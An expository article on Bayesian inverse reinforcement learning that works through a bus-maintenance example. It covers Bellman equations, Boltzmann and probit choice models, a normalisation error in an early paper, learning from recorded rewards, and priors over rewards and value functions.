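# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning: inferring what an expert values from behaviour, and how sure to be

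## What a value function is, and the problem of inferring one

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is a family of statistical methods for inferring a decision maker's goals from its choices. An observer starts with a probability distribution over the goals the decision maker might have, then updates it after watching some decisions. Researchers call the decision maker the expert because they often want a machine to learn a skill from it, but the expert can be anyone whose behaviour has been recorded. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the example of a health economist who studies physicians' treatment decisions to quantify how they implicitly trade off risk and benefit.

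In reinforcement learning, a program is given a reward and learns by trial and error how to collect as much of it as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) gets its name from reversing this process, inferring the reward from behaviour.

### Rewards, values and the Bellman equation

Both problems use the same model of sequential choice, the Markov decision process (MDP). *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′|s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

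Take a manager who looks after a city bus and decides once a month what to do with it. The bus has a good engine, has a worn engine, or is in the garage. With invented numbers, a month with a good engine brings a reward of 13, a month with a worn one 3, and a month in the garage 0. The manager can run the bus or send it in for a new engine. A good engine that runs for a month has an even chance of being worn by the next, and a worn engine stays worn for as long as it runs. A bus sent in spends the following month in the garage and then comes out with a good engine. The discount factor is 0.5, so a reward next month counts half as much as a reward now, and a reward in two months a quarter as much. (Real applications mostly use a γ much closer to 1; 0.5 keeps the arithmetic short.)

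It isn't obvious what to do with a worn engine. Running it brings 3 next month and the garage brings nothing, but a good engine comes after the garage. The value function V settles the comparison. V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onward, R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) and so on, for a manager who plays optimally. The Bellman equation links the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

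V(s) = R(s) + γ maxₐ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The action value Q* is the same quantity with the first action held fixed:

Q*(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)

V(s) is therefore the largest of the action values in s, and an optimal policy picks an action that attains it.

Since V appears on both sides of the equation, one has to solve for it. The simplest way is to start from any guess, say zero everywhere, and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. The first pass gives the rewards, which are 13, 3 and 0 for good, worn and garage. On the second pass, running a worn engine still looks better than the garage, and the values become 17, 4.5 and 6.5. The garage now has a higher value than the worn engine, so the best action for a worn bus switches, and the values climb towards 20, 8 and 10. This method works for any MDP with finitely many states and actions.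 As Rawat and Rust explain, each pass shrinks the distance between any two guesses by at least the factor γ, so there is exactly one solution and the passes converge to it from any starting guess.

| State | R | V | Q*, run the bus | Q*, send it in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good engine | 13 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Worn engine | 3 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| In the garage | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The garage has the lowest reward of the three states but a higher value than a worn engine, because a good engine is only a month away. With the same rewards and a discount factor of γ = 0.2, it is best to run a worn engine forever, since a manager that impatient gives little weight to the good months after the repair.

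We can also solve the Bellman equation for the reward. Singh, Chopin and Whiteley (2012), in *Bayesian Learning of Noisy Markov Decision Processes*, point out that V, γ and the transition probabilities together determine it. For the worn engine, the reward is the state's value minus the discounted value of the best next state, 8 − 0.5 × 10 = 3. An observer who infers V has therefore also inferred R, which is why some Bayesian methods infer the reward function and others infer the value function directly.

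### The inverse problem

Now suppose an observer knows how engines wear and how the garage works, but has none of the numbers in the table. The observer sees only that the manager runs buses with good engines and sends those with worn engines to the garage.

Russell (1998) posed this problem to machine learning researchers in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) repeat a version of it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which the observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of the environment, and must determine the reward function the agent is optimising. Ng and Russell (2000) stated the problem for MDPs in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and gave three algorithms, two for an observer who knows the expert's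 entire policy and a third for the more realistic case of a finite set of recorded trajectories.

The problem was studied before it was called inverse reinforcement learning. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, called it the inverse problem of optimal control theory and asked, for linear systems with quadratic costs, for all the performance criteria under which a given control law is optimal. Economists call it structural estimation. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Rust hypothesised that Zurcher minimised the expected discounted cost of operating each bus, and estimated those costs from monthly mileages and engine replacements. He published the general theory in 1988, after circulating it as a working paper, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation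 of Discrete Control Processes* (1985).

### Copying the expert, or planning for the expert's goal

A machine can learn to act like an expert without inferring rewards. Lecture notes from Stanford University divide imitation into two approaches. The direct one, behavioural cloning, treats the recorded pairs of states and actions as training examples and fits a map from states to actions. As Rawat and Rust note, cloning doesn't require the assumption that the expert's actions are optimal, and it may be enough where examples are plentiful and nothing changes. But the course notes *Inverse RL* describe how errors compound when a mistake by the copy leads to states that the expert seldom or never visited, where the training data are a poor guide and further mistakes are likely.

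The indirect approach is to infer the expert's reward and then compute a good policy for it. Abbeel and Ng did this in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their example was driving, where it is hard to specify exactly how to trade off one aim against another. Rawat and Rust describe a later study that inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to recommend routes, improving global route quality by 16–24%.

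Ng and Russell had a more general reason for wanting the reward. They called it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). The bus example shows what "transferable" means. Suppose the garage loses most of its mechanics, so that a bus in for repair now has only a one-in-four chance each month of coming out. A cloned policy still sends in every worn bus, because it copies decisions that depended on how the garage used to work as well as on what the manager wanted. The manager's rewards haven't changed, so a learner that has inferred them as 13, 3 and 0 can solve the Bellman equation again with the new probabilities. A worn bus is now worth 6 if it keeps running and about 4.9 if it goes in for repair, so the learner leaves it on the road, as the manager presumably would.

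Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same case in general terms. Even a slight change in the environment, such as in how noisy the effects of actions are, can make a learned policy unusable, whereas the reward function remains usable and at most needs extending to any new states. This mattered in practice for Rust because past engine prices and bus utilisation had hardly varied, so a purely descriptive model had almost no data for estimating the effect of a price rise. Denmark's car taxes raise the same difficulty, since they have long been among the highest in the world and have varied little. Rawat and Rust report that Gillingham and colleagues got round this by inferring what car buyers want under the existing taxes and then simulating their choices under other rates.

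All of this presumes that the inferred reward is the right one.

### Three rewards for one policy

Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit this observation to Russell, who made it in 1998. Control theorists had met the problem earlier. In *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, Casti (1980) worked out when two different criteria yield the same optimal control law.

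Ng and Russell found the exact condition for MDPs with finitely many states, which The Gradient reproduces. Label the actions so that the expert takes a₁ in every state. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under a₁ and Pₐ the matrix under another action a, and write R as a list of rewards, one per state. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

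in every entry, where I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value function of the expert's policy, so the condition comes down to this: the expert's action must lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. For the worn bus that means comparing the garage, at 10, with another month on a worn engine, at 8. A reward of zero everywhere meets the condition for any policy whatever.

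Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and used rules of thumb to choose among the rewards that fit. They preferred rewards under which the expert's action beats the next best by a wide margin, and rewards that are small and zero in most states. These rules are sensible enough and return a single reward function, but the expert's behaviour gives no reason to prefer that function over the others that fit.

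Ramachandran and Amir use a four-state problem to show what a single answer leaves out. In state s₁ the expert takes an action that leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to s₂ or s₃ with probability 0.3 each. Every other action has only one possible outcome. A high reward at any of these three states could explain why the expert's policy keeps returning to s₁. The most natural explanation is a reward at s₁ itself, but s₂ and s₃ are also reasonable, since the expert has a fair chance of reaching either from s₁. If a program reports only the first explanation, its user gets a reward that fits all the data but cannot know that two quite different ones also fit.

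This does little harm while the surroundings stay the same, because a learner can act on any of the three and still follow the expert's policy. It does harm when circumstances change, and coping with change was the main reason for inferring a reward. A second bus manager might dread breakdowns, so that a month on a worn engine has a reward of −3 instead of 3. With the garage at full strength, both managers run the good engines and send in the worn ones. After the mechanics leave, the first manager should keep worn buses running and the second should still send them in. If neither manager ever makes a mistake, a learner cannot distinguish them even with years of earlier records, and one that had settled on 3 would plan badly for the second manager without any warning.

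### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A Bayesian observer keeps both candidates and assigns each a probability. The prior, P(R), is the probability of a reward function before the observer sees any behaviour, and it can include outside knowledge, such as a belief that most states have little reward. The likelihood, P(D|R), is the probability of the recorded behaviour D if R were the expert's reward. Computing it requires a model of how the expert chooses and how often it errs. Bayes' theorem combines the prior and likelihood into the posterior, P(R|D) = P(D|R)P(R)/P(D), where P(D) makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the observer starts with even odds on the two managers and assumes that either would take the best action nine times in ten. Records from before the shortage are equally likely under both rewards, so the odds stay even however long the records are. Then the manager sends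 a worn bus in to the understaffed garage. That decision has probability 0.9 under the reward of −3 and 0.1 under the reward of 3, so the posterior probability of −3 rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A second such decision raises it to almost 0.99.

The fixed error rate in this calculation is crude. A manager is more likely to make a mistake when two actions are nearly as good as each other than when one is a disaster, so Ramachandran and Amir let the probability of an action rise with its Q*. On that assumption, even the records from before the shortage carry some information, because whether to send in a worn bus is a closer decision for the first manager, who should therefore get it wrong more often than the second.

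## How observed choices and rewards count as evidence

Ramachandran and Amir's idea is that an expert picks actions with a higher Q* more often. An observer needs to express this idea as a formula to compute the likelihood.

### From a record of behaviour to a product of choices

A record D lists the states s₁, …, s_T that an expert passed through and the actions a₁, …, a_T that the expert took there. At each step the expert chooses an action and the environment then moves to a new state, so the probability of the whole record is

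P(D|R) = p(s₁) · P(a₁|s₁, R) · p(s₂|s₁, a₁) · P(a₂|s₂, R) · … · P(a_T|s_T, R)

Only the choice probabilities depend on R. The transition probabilities describe how engines wear and how the garage works, and they have the same values whatever the manager wants. Their product is therefore a constant that multiplies both P(D|R) and P(D). It cancels when one divides by the other in Bayes' theorem, as Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show. What remains is

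P(R|D) ∝ P(R) · P(a₁|s₁, R) · P(a₂|s₂, R) · … · P(a_T|s_T, R)

If an engine wears out in March and the manager makes a decision in April, only the decision is evidence about the manager's goals. The transition probabilities still matter because they affect Q* and therefore every choice probability. The cancellation also assumes that the observer knows them. An observer who has to learn how fast engines wear from the same record must keep the transition terms. Bajgar and colleagues describe an extension that infers the reward and the transition probabilities together.

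Multiplying the probabilities of the choices together requires two further assumptions, which Ramachandran and Amir state. The first is that the expert is trying to collect reward, not trying out actions to see what they do. The second is that the expert's policy stays the same throughout, whatever happened in earlier steps. A manager in the first months of the job might well violate both assumptions.

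### The Boltzmann model

The most common formula for a single choice is the Boltzmann model:

P(a|s, R) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ*(s, a′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all actions available in s and makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the expert chooses the best action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between action values, since adding the same number to every value multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

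Of the two bus managers, the easygoing one gets a reward of 3 from a month on a worn engine, and the cautious one, who dreads breakdowns, gets −3. For a worn bus, the Bellman equation gives the cautious manager action values of 1.5 for sending it in and −2.3 for running it. The easygoing manager's values are 8 for sending it in and 7 for running it. With β = 1, the cautious manager sends in a worn bus with probability 0.98 and the easygoing one with probability 0.73. The managers also differ on good engines. The cautious manager is so afraid of ending up with a worn engine that running a good one (17.8) is barely better than sending it in (17.5). That manager therefore runs a good bus with probability only 0.59, compared with 0.88 for the easygoing manager.

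Records from before the mechanics left can now distinguish the two managers, though they were worthless under a fixed error rate. Each worn bus sent in multiplies the odds in favour of the cautious manager by 1.34, and each month that a good bus runs multiplies the odds in favour of the easygoing one by 1.49. This evidence comes entirely from the frequency of mistakes, so it depends on the assumption that mistakes become rarer as the gap grows, exactly as the formula prescribes.

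### The probit model

Singh and colleagues use a different model, in which the expert picks the action with the largest Q*(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is Gaussian noise drawn afresh for each decision. (They add the noise to the expected value of the next state. Since the current reward is the same for every action, this changes only the scale of the noise, by a factor of γ.) The probability of a choice is then the probability that the chosen action comes out on top, which is an integral over as many dimensions as there are actions and in general has no closed form. Sell and Singh (2020), in *Trace-Class Gaussian Priors for Bayesian Learning of Neural Networks with MCMC*, assume that the noise is independent across actions with the same standard deviation σ, which leaves a single integral:

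P(a|s, R) = ∫ (1/σ) φ((t − Q*(s, a))/σ) Πⱼ Φ((t − Q*(s, j))/σ) dt

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, and j runs over the other actions. The variable t is the value of action a after noise is added. The product is the probability that every other action has a noisy value below t, and the integral averages this probability over all values of t.

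Suppose the easygoing manager can also sell a worn bus, and that selling has an action value of 5. For the Boltzmann model with β = 1, subtracting the largest value, 8, from all three and taking exponentials gives 1 for the garage, 0.368 for running the bus and 0.050 for selling it. Dividing each by their sum, 1.418, gives the probabilities. The probit model requires evaluating the integral numerically.

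| Action for a worn bus | Q* | Boltzmann, β = 1 | Probit, σ = 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send it in | 8 | 0.705 | 0.695 |
| Run it | 7 | 0.259 | 0.282 |
| Sell it | 5 | 0.035 | 0.023 |

The value 1.28 makes the comparison fair because it matches the noise implied by the Boltzmann model. That model gives the same choice probabilities as an expert who adds independent extreme-value (Gumbel) noise to each Q* and picks the largest result. For β = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.28. Economists use the same formula because it follows from this kind of noise. *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models*, a survey by Aguirregabiria and Mira, lists extreme-value noise among the features of Rust's model.

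The choice between the Boltzmann and probit models hardly matters for ordinary decisions, but it matters a great deal for blunders. An expert who has two actions, one of them worse by 10, takes the worse one about once in 22,000 decisions under the Boltzmann model and once in 60 million under the probit model with the same spread of noise. So if a good expert made this mistake once, an observer using the probit model would revise the inferred values much more drastically to make the action look reasonable than one using the Boltzmann model.

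The models also differ in how they handle nearly identical actions. In the earlier example, the manager can only run a worn bus or send it in. If an identical garage opens next door and the observer lists the two garages as separate actions, the Boltzmann probability of sending the bus in rises from 0.73 to 0.84, although nothing a manager would care about has changed. Singh and colleagues allow the noise to be correlated across actions, so a probit observer can give both garages the same noise and keep the probability at 0.71. This approach involves the harder integral, but they avoid computing it by sampling the noisy action values as further unknowns.

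Bajgar and colleagues mention other choice models that fit the same framework. Under the maximum entropy model, the probability of a whole trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Under sparse-noise models, the expert acts rationally except for occasional deviations.

### Two readings of the noise

Singh and colleagues give two possible interpretations of the noise in the probit model. In the first, the expert has the right policy but occasionally carries it out badly, mostly when several actions are nearly as good as each other. In the second, the noise is a part of the reward that only the expert sees. The full state is then the pair (s, ε), the reward for taking action a is R(s) + ε(a), and the expert makes no mistakes. For example, a manager who keeps a worn bus on the road may have heard that morning that the garage is short of parts, which no mileage record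 would show.

The two readings give the same choice probabilities for a given V, so choices alone can't decide between them, but they imply different rewards. Suppose an observer infers values of 20, 8 and 10 for a good engine, a worn engine and the garage, with σ = 1.28. If the noise is a slip, the reward for a month on a worn engine is 8 − 0.5 × 10 = 3, as before. If the noise is a private reward, the manager expects to gain from being able to pick whichever action happens to be attractive that month. This option is worth about 0.33 in the worn state, which lowers the inferred reward there to about 2.67.

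How a learner who takes over the buses should act also depends on why the expert deviated. If the deviations were slips, the learner can do better than the expert by always taking the action with the highest Q*, but if the expert was responding to something the learner can't see, that policy may do worse than the expert's.

Singh and colleagues add that the model remains reasonable even for an expert whose actions look inefficient or erratic, because the expert and the observer may have different criteria. That is true, but an expert can also be erratic for no reason, and the model can then account for this only through σ. The size of σ is meaningful only relative to the values, since doubling σ and all the values leaves every choice probability unchanged.

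### A normalising term that isn't constant

Ramachandran and Amir write the probability of one observation as exp(βQ*(sᵢ, aᵢ))/Zᵢ, where Zᵢ makes the probabilities add up to one. For the whole record, they combine the Zᵢ terms into a single Z, then merge Z with P(D) into one constant in front of the posterior. They say this constant is hard to compute but doesn't matter, because their sampling algorithm only needs the ratio of the posterior at two reward functions.

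The remark is correct for P(D), which is the same for all reward functions. But Zᵢ is the sum of exp(βQ*(sᵢ, a)) over the available actions, and every term in that sum depends on R, so Zᵢ doesn't cancel from the ratio. Their proof that the sampler converges quickly also omits Zᵢ and uses only the sum of the Q* values.

The bus managers show how much leaving out Zᵢ matters. When a worn bus is sent in, the chosen action has a value of 8 for the easygoing manager and about 1.5 for the cautious one. With β = 1, this single observation favours the easygoing manager by about 700 to 1 if Zᵢ is left out, but the cautious manager by 1.34 to 1 if it is included. The shortened formula favours reward functions that give the expert's action a high value, whereas the evidence depends on how much better that action was than the alternatives.

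Adding 1 to the reward of every state raises all action values by 1/(1 − γ) and doesn't change the expert's choices. But the shortened formula multiplies the likelihood of each observation by exp(β/(1 − γ)). If the prior is uniform between −Rmax and Rmax, the most probable reward function is therefore always the one that gives Rmax to every state, which gives the expert no reason to prefer one action over another.

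The remedy is to compute the sum separately for each observed state, as Bajgar and colleagues do. The logarithm of the likelihood is then

Σᵢ [βQ*(sᵢ, aᵢ) − log Σₐ exp(βQ*(sᵢ, a))]

which stays the same when all rewards rise together. It costs next to nothing, because Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm works out the values of all the actions anyway. Bajgar and colleagues in fact credit the properly normalised choice model to the 2007 paper, and the Zᵢ in its formula for a single observation supports them. The error seems to have crept in between that formula and the posterior.

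### What a recorded reward would add

So far the evidence has consisted of states and actions. Sell and Singh first describe the expert's data as states, actions and rewards, but they then define it as only pairs of states and actions, and their likelihood uses nothing else. Any rewards in the record therefore have no effect on their posterior.

Recorded rewards could be very informative. If the record shows that a month on a worn engine brought the manager 3, then by the Bellman equation any candidate value function must satisfy

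V(worn) − 0.5 × max(V(worn), V(garage)) = 3

This immediately rules out the cautious manager, which years of faultless decisions could not do. But it works only if the 3 is the manager's own reward, not just a number somebody wrote down.

Guo, Ho and Singh (2025), in *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, build a complete method on this equation. It is a method for reinforcement learning and has no expert in it. An agent acts, receives rewards and has to work out Q*. Its own actions are no evidence about Q*, since it takes many of them before it has any idea which are good. All the evidence comes from the rewards. For each state and action that the agent has tried, the expected reward r(s, a) must satisfy

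r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′|s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Guo and colleagues set γ = 1, which is possible because their tasks end in a goal state after which there are no more rewards. When rewards are noisy, the likelihood of a candidate Q is the probability density of the noise at the difference between the reward received and the right-hand side.

Many earlier Bayesian methods for learning Q* replaced the next state's value with a fixed current guess and treated the result as data. Guo and colleagues object that the likelihood then changes with every new guess, so it is hard to say what the posterior represents. Their own likelihood uses the same candidate Q for both the current value and the next state's value.

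### Why exact rewards are awkward

Rewards without noise carry more information than noisy ones, but they are harder to compute with because a candidate Q either satisfies the equation exactly or is impossible. Statisticians call this a degenerate likelihood.

Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has a single decision between two actions, a loop and an exit. Both give a reward of −1, but the loop leads back to the same state and the exit ends the task. The true action values are −2 for the loop and −1 for the exit. An agent that has tried only the loop can conclude that the loop is worth 1 less than the better of the two actions, so the exit must be worth exactly 1 more than the loop. The pairs of values that fit form a line in the plane of possible values. The exit is better at every point on this line, so the agent can already act correctly, although the data don't determine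 what either action is worth. But because a line has no area, an algorithm that proposes random points in the plane will practically never land on it.

Guo and colleagues therefore pretend that the rewards contain a little Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation τ they call the tolerance. The idea comes from approximate Bayesian computation, a family of methods that keep a candidate if the data it would produce are close enough to the real data. The tolerance widens the line into a narrow band, which an algorithm can explore.

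A large tolerance makes the posterior easy to compute but wrong. Suppose one action gives a reward of 2 now and nothing later, while another gives 1 now and 1.5 later. The agent has seen all four rewards, so no uncertainty remains, and the second action is better because its rewards total 2.5. Guo and colleagues derive a formula for the posterior probability of the wrong choice in such a task. If the prior on each action value has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the worse action has a probability of 54% at a tolerance of 1 and below 1% at a tolerance of 0.1.

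Loops cause more trouble. Suppose the agent with the loop and the exit tries both, and a candidate values the loop above the exit. The equation then compares the loop's value minus itself, which is 0, with a reward of −1. The error is 1 whether the loop is worth 5 or 5,000, so with a loose tolerance the likelihood does nothing to rule out absurdly large values. Guo and colleagues prove that this happens, at γ = 1, in every task of the type they study where some policy can loop forever. A discount factor below 1 helps, as does a prior that excludes such candidates, though Guo and colleagues regard designing such priors as an open problem.

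### Tightening the tolerance step by step

The algorithm of Guo and colleagues starts with a loose tolerance and tightens it as far as the computation allows. It is a sequential Monte Carlo method, which represents the posterior by a set of weighted candidates, or particles, each of which is a full table of action values. The algorithm gives new observations their own loose tolerance, tightens it until it matches that of the older data, and then tightens the tolerance for all the data together. At each step it reweights the particles by how well they fit, choosing the step size to keep the weight from concentrating on a few particles. If the weight concentrates anyway, it drops light particles and copies heavy ones. It then moves all the particles with a few rounds of MCMC.

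Unusually, the algorithm can raise the tolerance again. If the particles have stopped moving properly, their spread is no longer a good guide to the posterior, so the algorithm loosens the tolerance until they move again. It stops tightening the tolerance when the average error in the Bellman equation no longer improves.

For each episode, the agent draws one particle at random and follows the policy that is best for that particle. It therefore tries each policy about as often as the policy's posterior probability of being optimal. Guo and colleagues tested this on Deep Sea, a benchmark in which a diver starts at the top left of a square grid and sinks one row per move, going left or right. A treasure at the bottom right gives a reward of 1. In a grid of depth 10, each move to the right gives a reward of −0.001 and each move to the left gives 0.001, so until the diver finds the treasure,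 the rewards favour moving away from it. Reaching the treasure takes nine moves to the right in a row, which a diver moving at random would make once in 512 dives on average.

On this grid, the new method lost much less reward while learning than two established methods, PSRL and bootstrapped DQN, and its losses levelled off after roughly 200 episodes. PSRL draws a model of the environment from a posterior and plans with it, and bootstrapped DQN trains an ensemble of neural networks. In larger grids, up to depth 40, the new method's learning time grew roughly as the depth to the power 3.4 to 3.6, compared with 6.8 for PSRL. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies learning time by about 11 for the new method and about 110 for PSRL.

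These differences are large, but the comparison with the two rivals averages only three runs. Deep Sea is also fully deterministic, which suits a method that treats each reward as an exact equation. For depths of 20 or more, Guo and colleagues also switched off part of the adaptation and used pilot runs to find a workable tolerance. The amount of computation grows with the square of the amount of data unless one approximates further.

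The likelihood is the useful part for an observer of an expert. If the record includes the expert's true rewards and the noise in the choices consists of slips, the choices and rewards both depend on the same Q*, so the observer can multiply their probabilities.

### Choices and wages together

Economists had already combined observed choices and rewards in the 1990s. Geweke and Keane (1996; published as a book chapter in 2000) proposed a method for data with choices and partly observed payoffs in *Bayesian Inference for Dynamic Choice Models Without the Need for Dynamic Programming*. Geweke, Houser and Keane (1999) explain the method in detail for a model of careers in *Simulation Based Inference for Dynamic Multinomial Choice Models*. In each of 40 periods, a person works in one of two occupations, goes to school or stays at home. The data contain every choice, and a wage whenever the person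 works. They don't contain the wage that the other occupation would have paid, or how much the person enjoys any of the four options.

The action value in this model is the current payoff plus a term for the future:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + F(s, a)

The usual way to find F is to solve the Bellman equation for every candidate set of payoffs, which is slow and assumes that people forecast their futures correctly. Geweke and Keane instead let F be a flexible polynomial in the person's schooling, work experience and age, and infer its coefficients along with the other unknowns. A Gibbs sampler, a form of MCMC, repeatedly fills in the missing wages and the unobserved differences in value, then redraws the parameters given those.

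Geweke and colleagues tested this on simulated careers of 2,000 people, whose true values they knew. The method recovered the wage equations well, even when the simulated people planned optimally and the polynomial could only approximate their reasoning. Most estimates lay within two posterior standard deviations of the truth. Policies built from the inferred F reduced people's lifetime payoffs by between 0.05% and 0.3% and agreed with the optimal choice about nine times in ten. The schooling payoffs, which never appear in the data, were estimated less accurately, and the spread of people's non-wage payoffs was even harder to estimate. Each data set needed 40,000 cycles at about three a minute, or roughly nine days on a workstation of the time.

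In the same simulations, an ordinary regression on the observed wages alone gave badly biased estimates. People tend to take a job when it happens to pay them well, so the observed wages are an unrepresentative sample of the wages on offer. The choice model corrects for this because it accounts for why some wages are missing. The wage data also allow the inferred values to be expressed in dollars, which isn't possible with choices alone.

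### When the recorded reward is the wrong one

In Guo and colleagues' setting, the reward can't be the wrong one because the task is to maximise it, but an expert may value other things. A wage, for example, is only part of what people get from a job, so Geweke and colleagues give every option a non-wage payoff that the data don't contain. Treating pay as the whole reward would make anyone who took a pleasant job at a lower wage look irrational.

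Suppose the bus company records monthly revenue of 13 with a good engine, 3 with a worn engine and 0 when the bus is in the garage, and an observer treats these figures as the manager's rewards. The observer then gives zero posterior probability to the hypothesis that the manager is cautious and values a month with a worn engine at −3 rather than 3. No later decision by the manager can change that, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence, so odds of zero stay at zero.

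Treating the revenue as a noisy measurement of the reward barely helps if the noise is modelled as independent from month to month. With a standard deviation of 2, each recorded 3 favours the easygoing manager by 90 to 1. The strongest evidence the other way comes from the cautious manager's decisions to keep sending in worn buses after the mechanics left, but with β = 1 each of these favours the cautious manager by only 3.6 to 1. Every month with a worn engine adds one recorded 3 and one such decision, so more data make the observer surer of the wrong answer. This happens because the model treats a permanent difference between revenue and reward as random error that would average out.

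In a better model, the reward is the recorded figure plus an unknown gap h(s) that stays the same from month to month. The observer then uses the choices to estimate the gap. How much the revenue figures help depends on the prior for h. If the observer has good reason to think that the gap is small, or the same in many states, the figures help a lot. If the gap could be anything in any state, the observer can learn only from the choices.

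## Priors over rewards and over value functions, and what data cannot settle

A prior makes up for missing data when the record of behaviour is short. It also permanently sets the relative probability of reward functions that predict exactly the same choices, since no record can change it.

### Priors on rewards

Ramachandran and Amir let the reward depend on the state alone, because they expect a typical record of behaviour to contain little information about the value of individual actions and they want to avoid overfitting. Most of their priors treat the rewards of different states as independent draws from one distribution, the simplest being uniform between −Rmax and Rmax. To avoid choosing an Rmax, they suggest the flat prior P(R) = 1 over all reward functions. This prior is improper, meaning its integral is infinite, and with a properly normalised likelihood the posterior is improper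 too. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the likelihood, so the posterior stays constant in that direction out to infinity.

Gaussian and Laplace priors centred on zero suit problems in which most states have negligible rewards. The Laplace prior has a sharper peak and heavier tails, so it fits problems in which nearly all rewards are negligible but a few are very large. If both priors have the same standard deviation, a reward more than four standard deviations from zero has a probability of about 1 in 290 under the Laplace prior and 1 in 16,000 under the Gaussian. Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior. The algorithm's preference for small rewards, one of the earlier rules of thumb, therefore acts as a Laplace prior in that case.

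For planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones, Ramachandran and Amir propose a Beta prior with density proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)), where x = r/Rmax. This density has equally high peaks at both ends of the range, so it puts about 20% of states in the top tenth and 20% in the bottom tenth. That is too many high-reward states for a problem with only a few goals. A Beta distribution with unequal exponents would fit better.

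Their last prior drops independence. They tested it on adventure games, in which an agent looks for treasure in a dungeon and a state is a list of facts such as whether the agent has the key and whether the door is locked. States that differ in one fact often have similar rewards, since a locked door no longer matters once the agent has the treasure. To express this they borrow the Ising model from the physics of magnets:

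P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s))

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states and the second over all states. With the signs as printed, neighbours tend to agree only if J is negative. This prior gave inferred rewards clearly closer to the truth than uniform or Gaussian priors did, but the games were exactly the kind that it describes.

### From values back to rewards

An observer can instead put the prior on the value function, since the values determine the rewards. If the reward may depend on the action as well as the state, solving the Bellman equation for it gives the inverse Bellman map:

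R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′|s, a) maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)

Computing Q* from R takes many passes through the Bellman equation, but recovering R from Q* takes only one. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on this difference.

The map also shows which functions are admissible, meaning that they are the optimal values for some reward function. If we compute R from any bounded table Q, then Q satisfies the Bellman equation for R. That equation has only one solution, so Q must be the Q* of R. Therefore, if rewards may depend on the action, every bounded Q is admissible and corresponds to exactly one R.

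If rewards depend on the state alone, most tables fail. The map must give the same reward for every action in a state, which requires

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = γ Σ [p(s′|s, a) − p(s′|s, b)] maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

for every pair of actions a and b. For a worn bus, the easygoing manager's action values are 8 for sending it in and 7 for running it. The garage is worth 10 and another month with a worn engine 8, so the right-hand side is 0.5 × (10 − 8) = 1, as it should be. Lower the 7 to 6 and the condition fails. The new table is still admissible for a manager whose reward depends on the action, with 3 for sending a worn bus in and 2 for running it, but no state-only reward produces it.

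A prior is easier to place on state values than on Q. When rewards depend only on the state, every bounded V is admissible, because the reward R(s) = V(s) − γ maxₐ Σ p(s′|s, a)V(s′) produces it. An observer can therefore choose a prior on V freely and compute Q from it, whereas a prior that draws the entries of Q independently would almost never produce an admissible table. Further restrictions on the rewards constrain V. For example, values of 20, 8 and 17 for a good engine, a worn engine and the garage imply a reward of 8 − 0.5 × 17 = −0.5 for the worn engine, so an observer who is sure that no month has a negative reward must exclude these values.

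### What a prior on values implies about rewards

If an observer gives the three bus values independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1, the rewards are not independent. The reward in the garage is V(garage) − 0.5V(good), and the reward for a good engine is V(good) minus half the value of the best prospect for next month, which may be the garage. Each value can therefore raise one reward and lower the other, and the two rewards have a prior correlation of −0.66. In general, independent values make the reward of a state negatively correlated with the reward of the state it leads to. Two states that lead to the same place have positively correlated rewards, because the map from values to rewards subtracts the same value from both.

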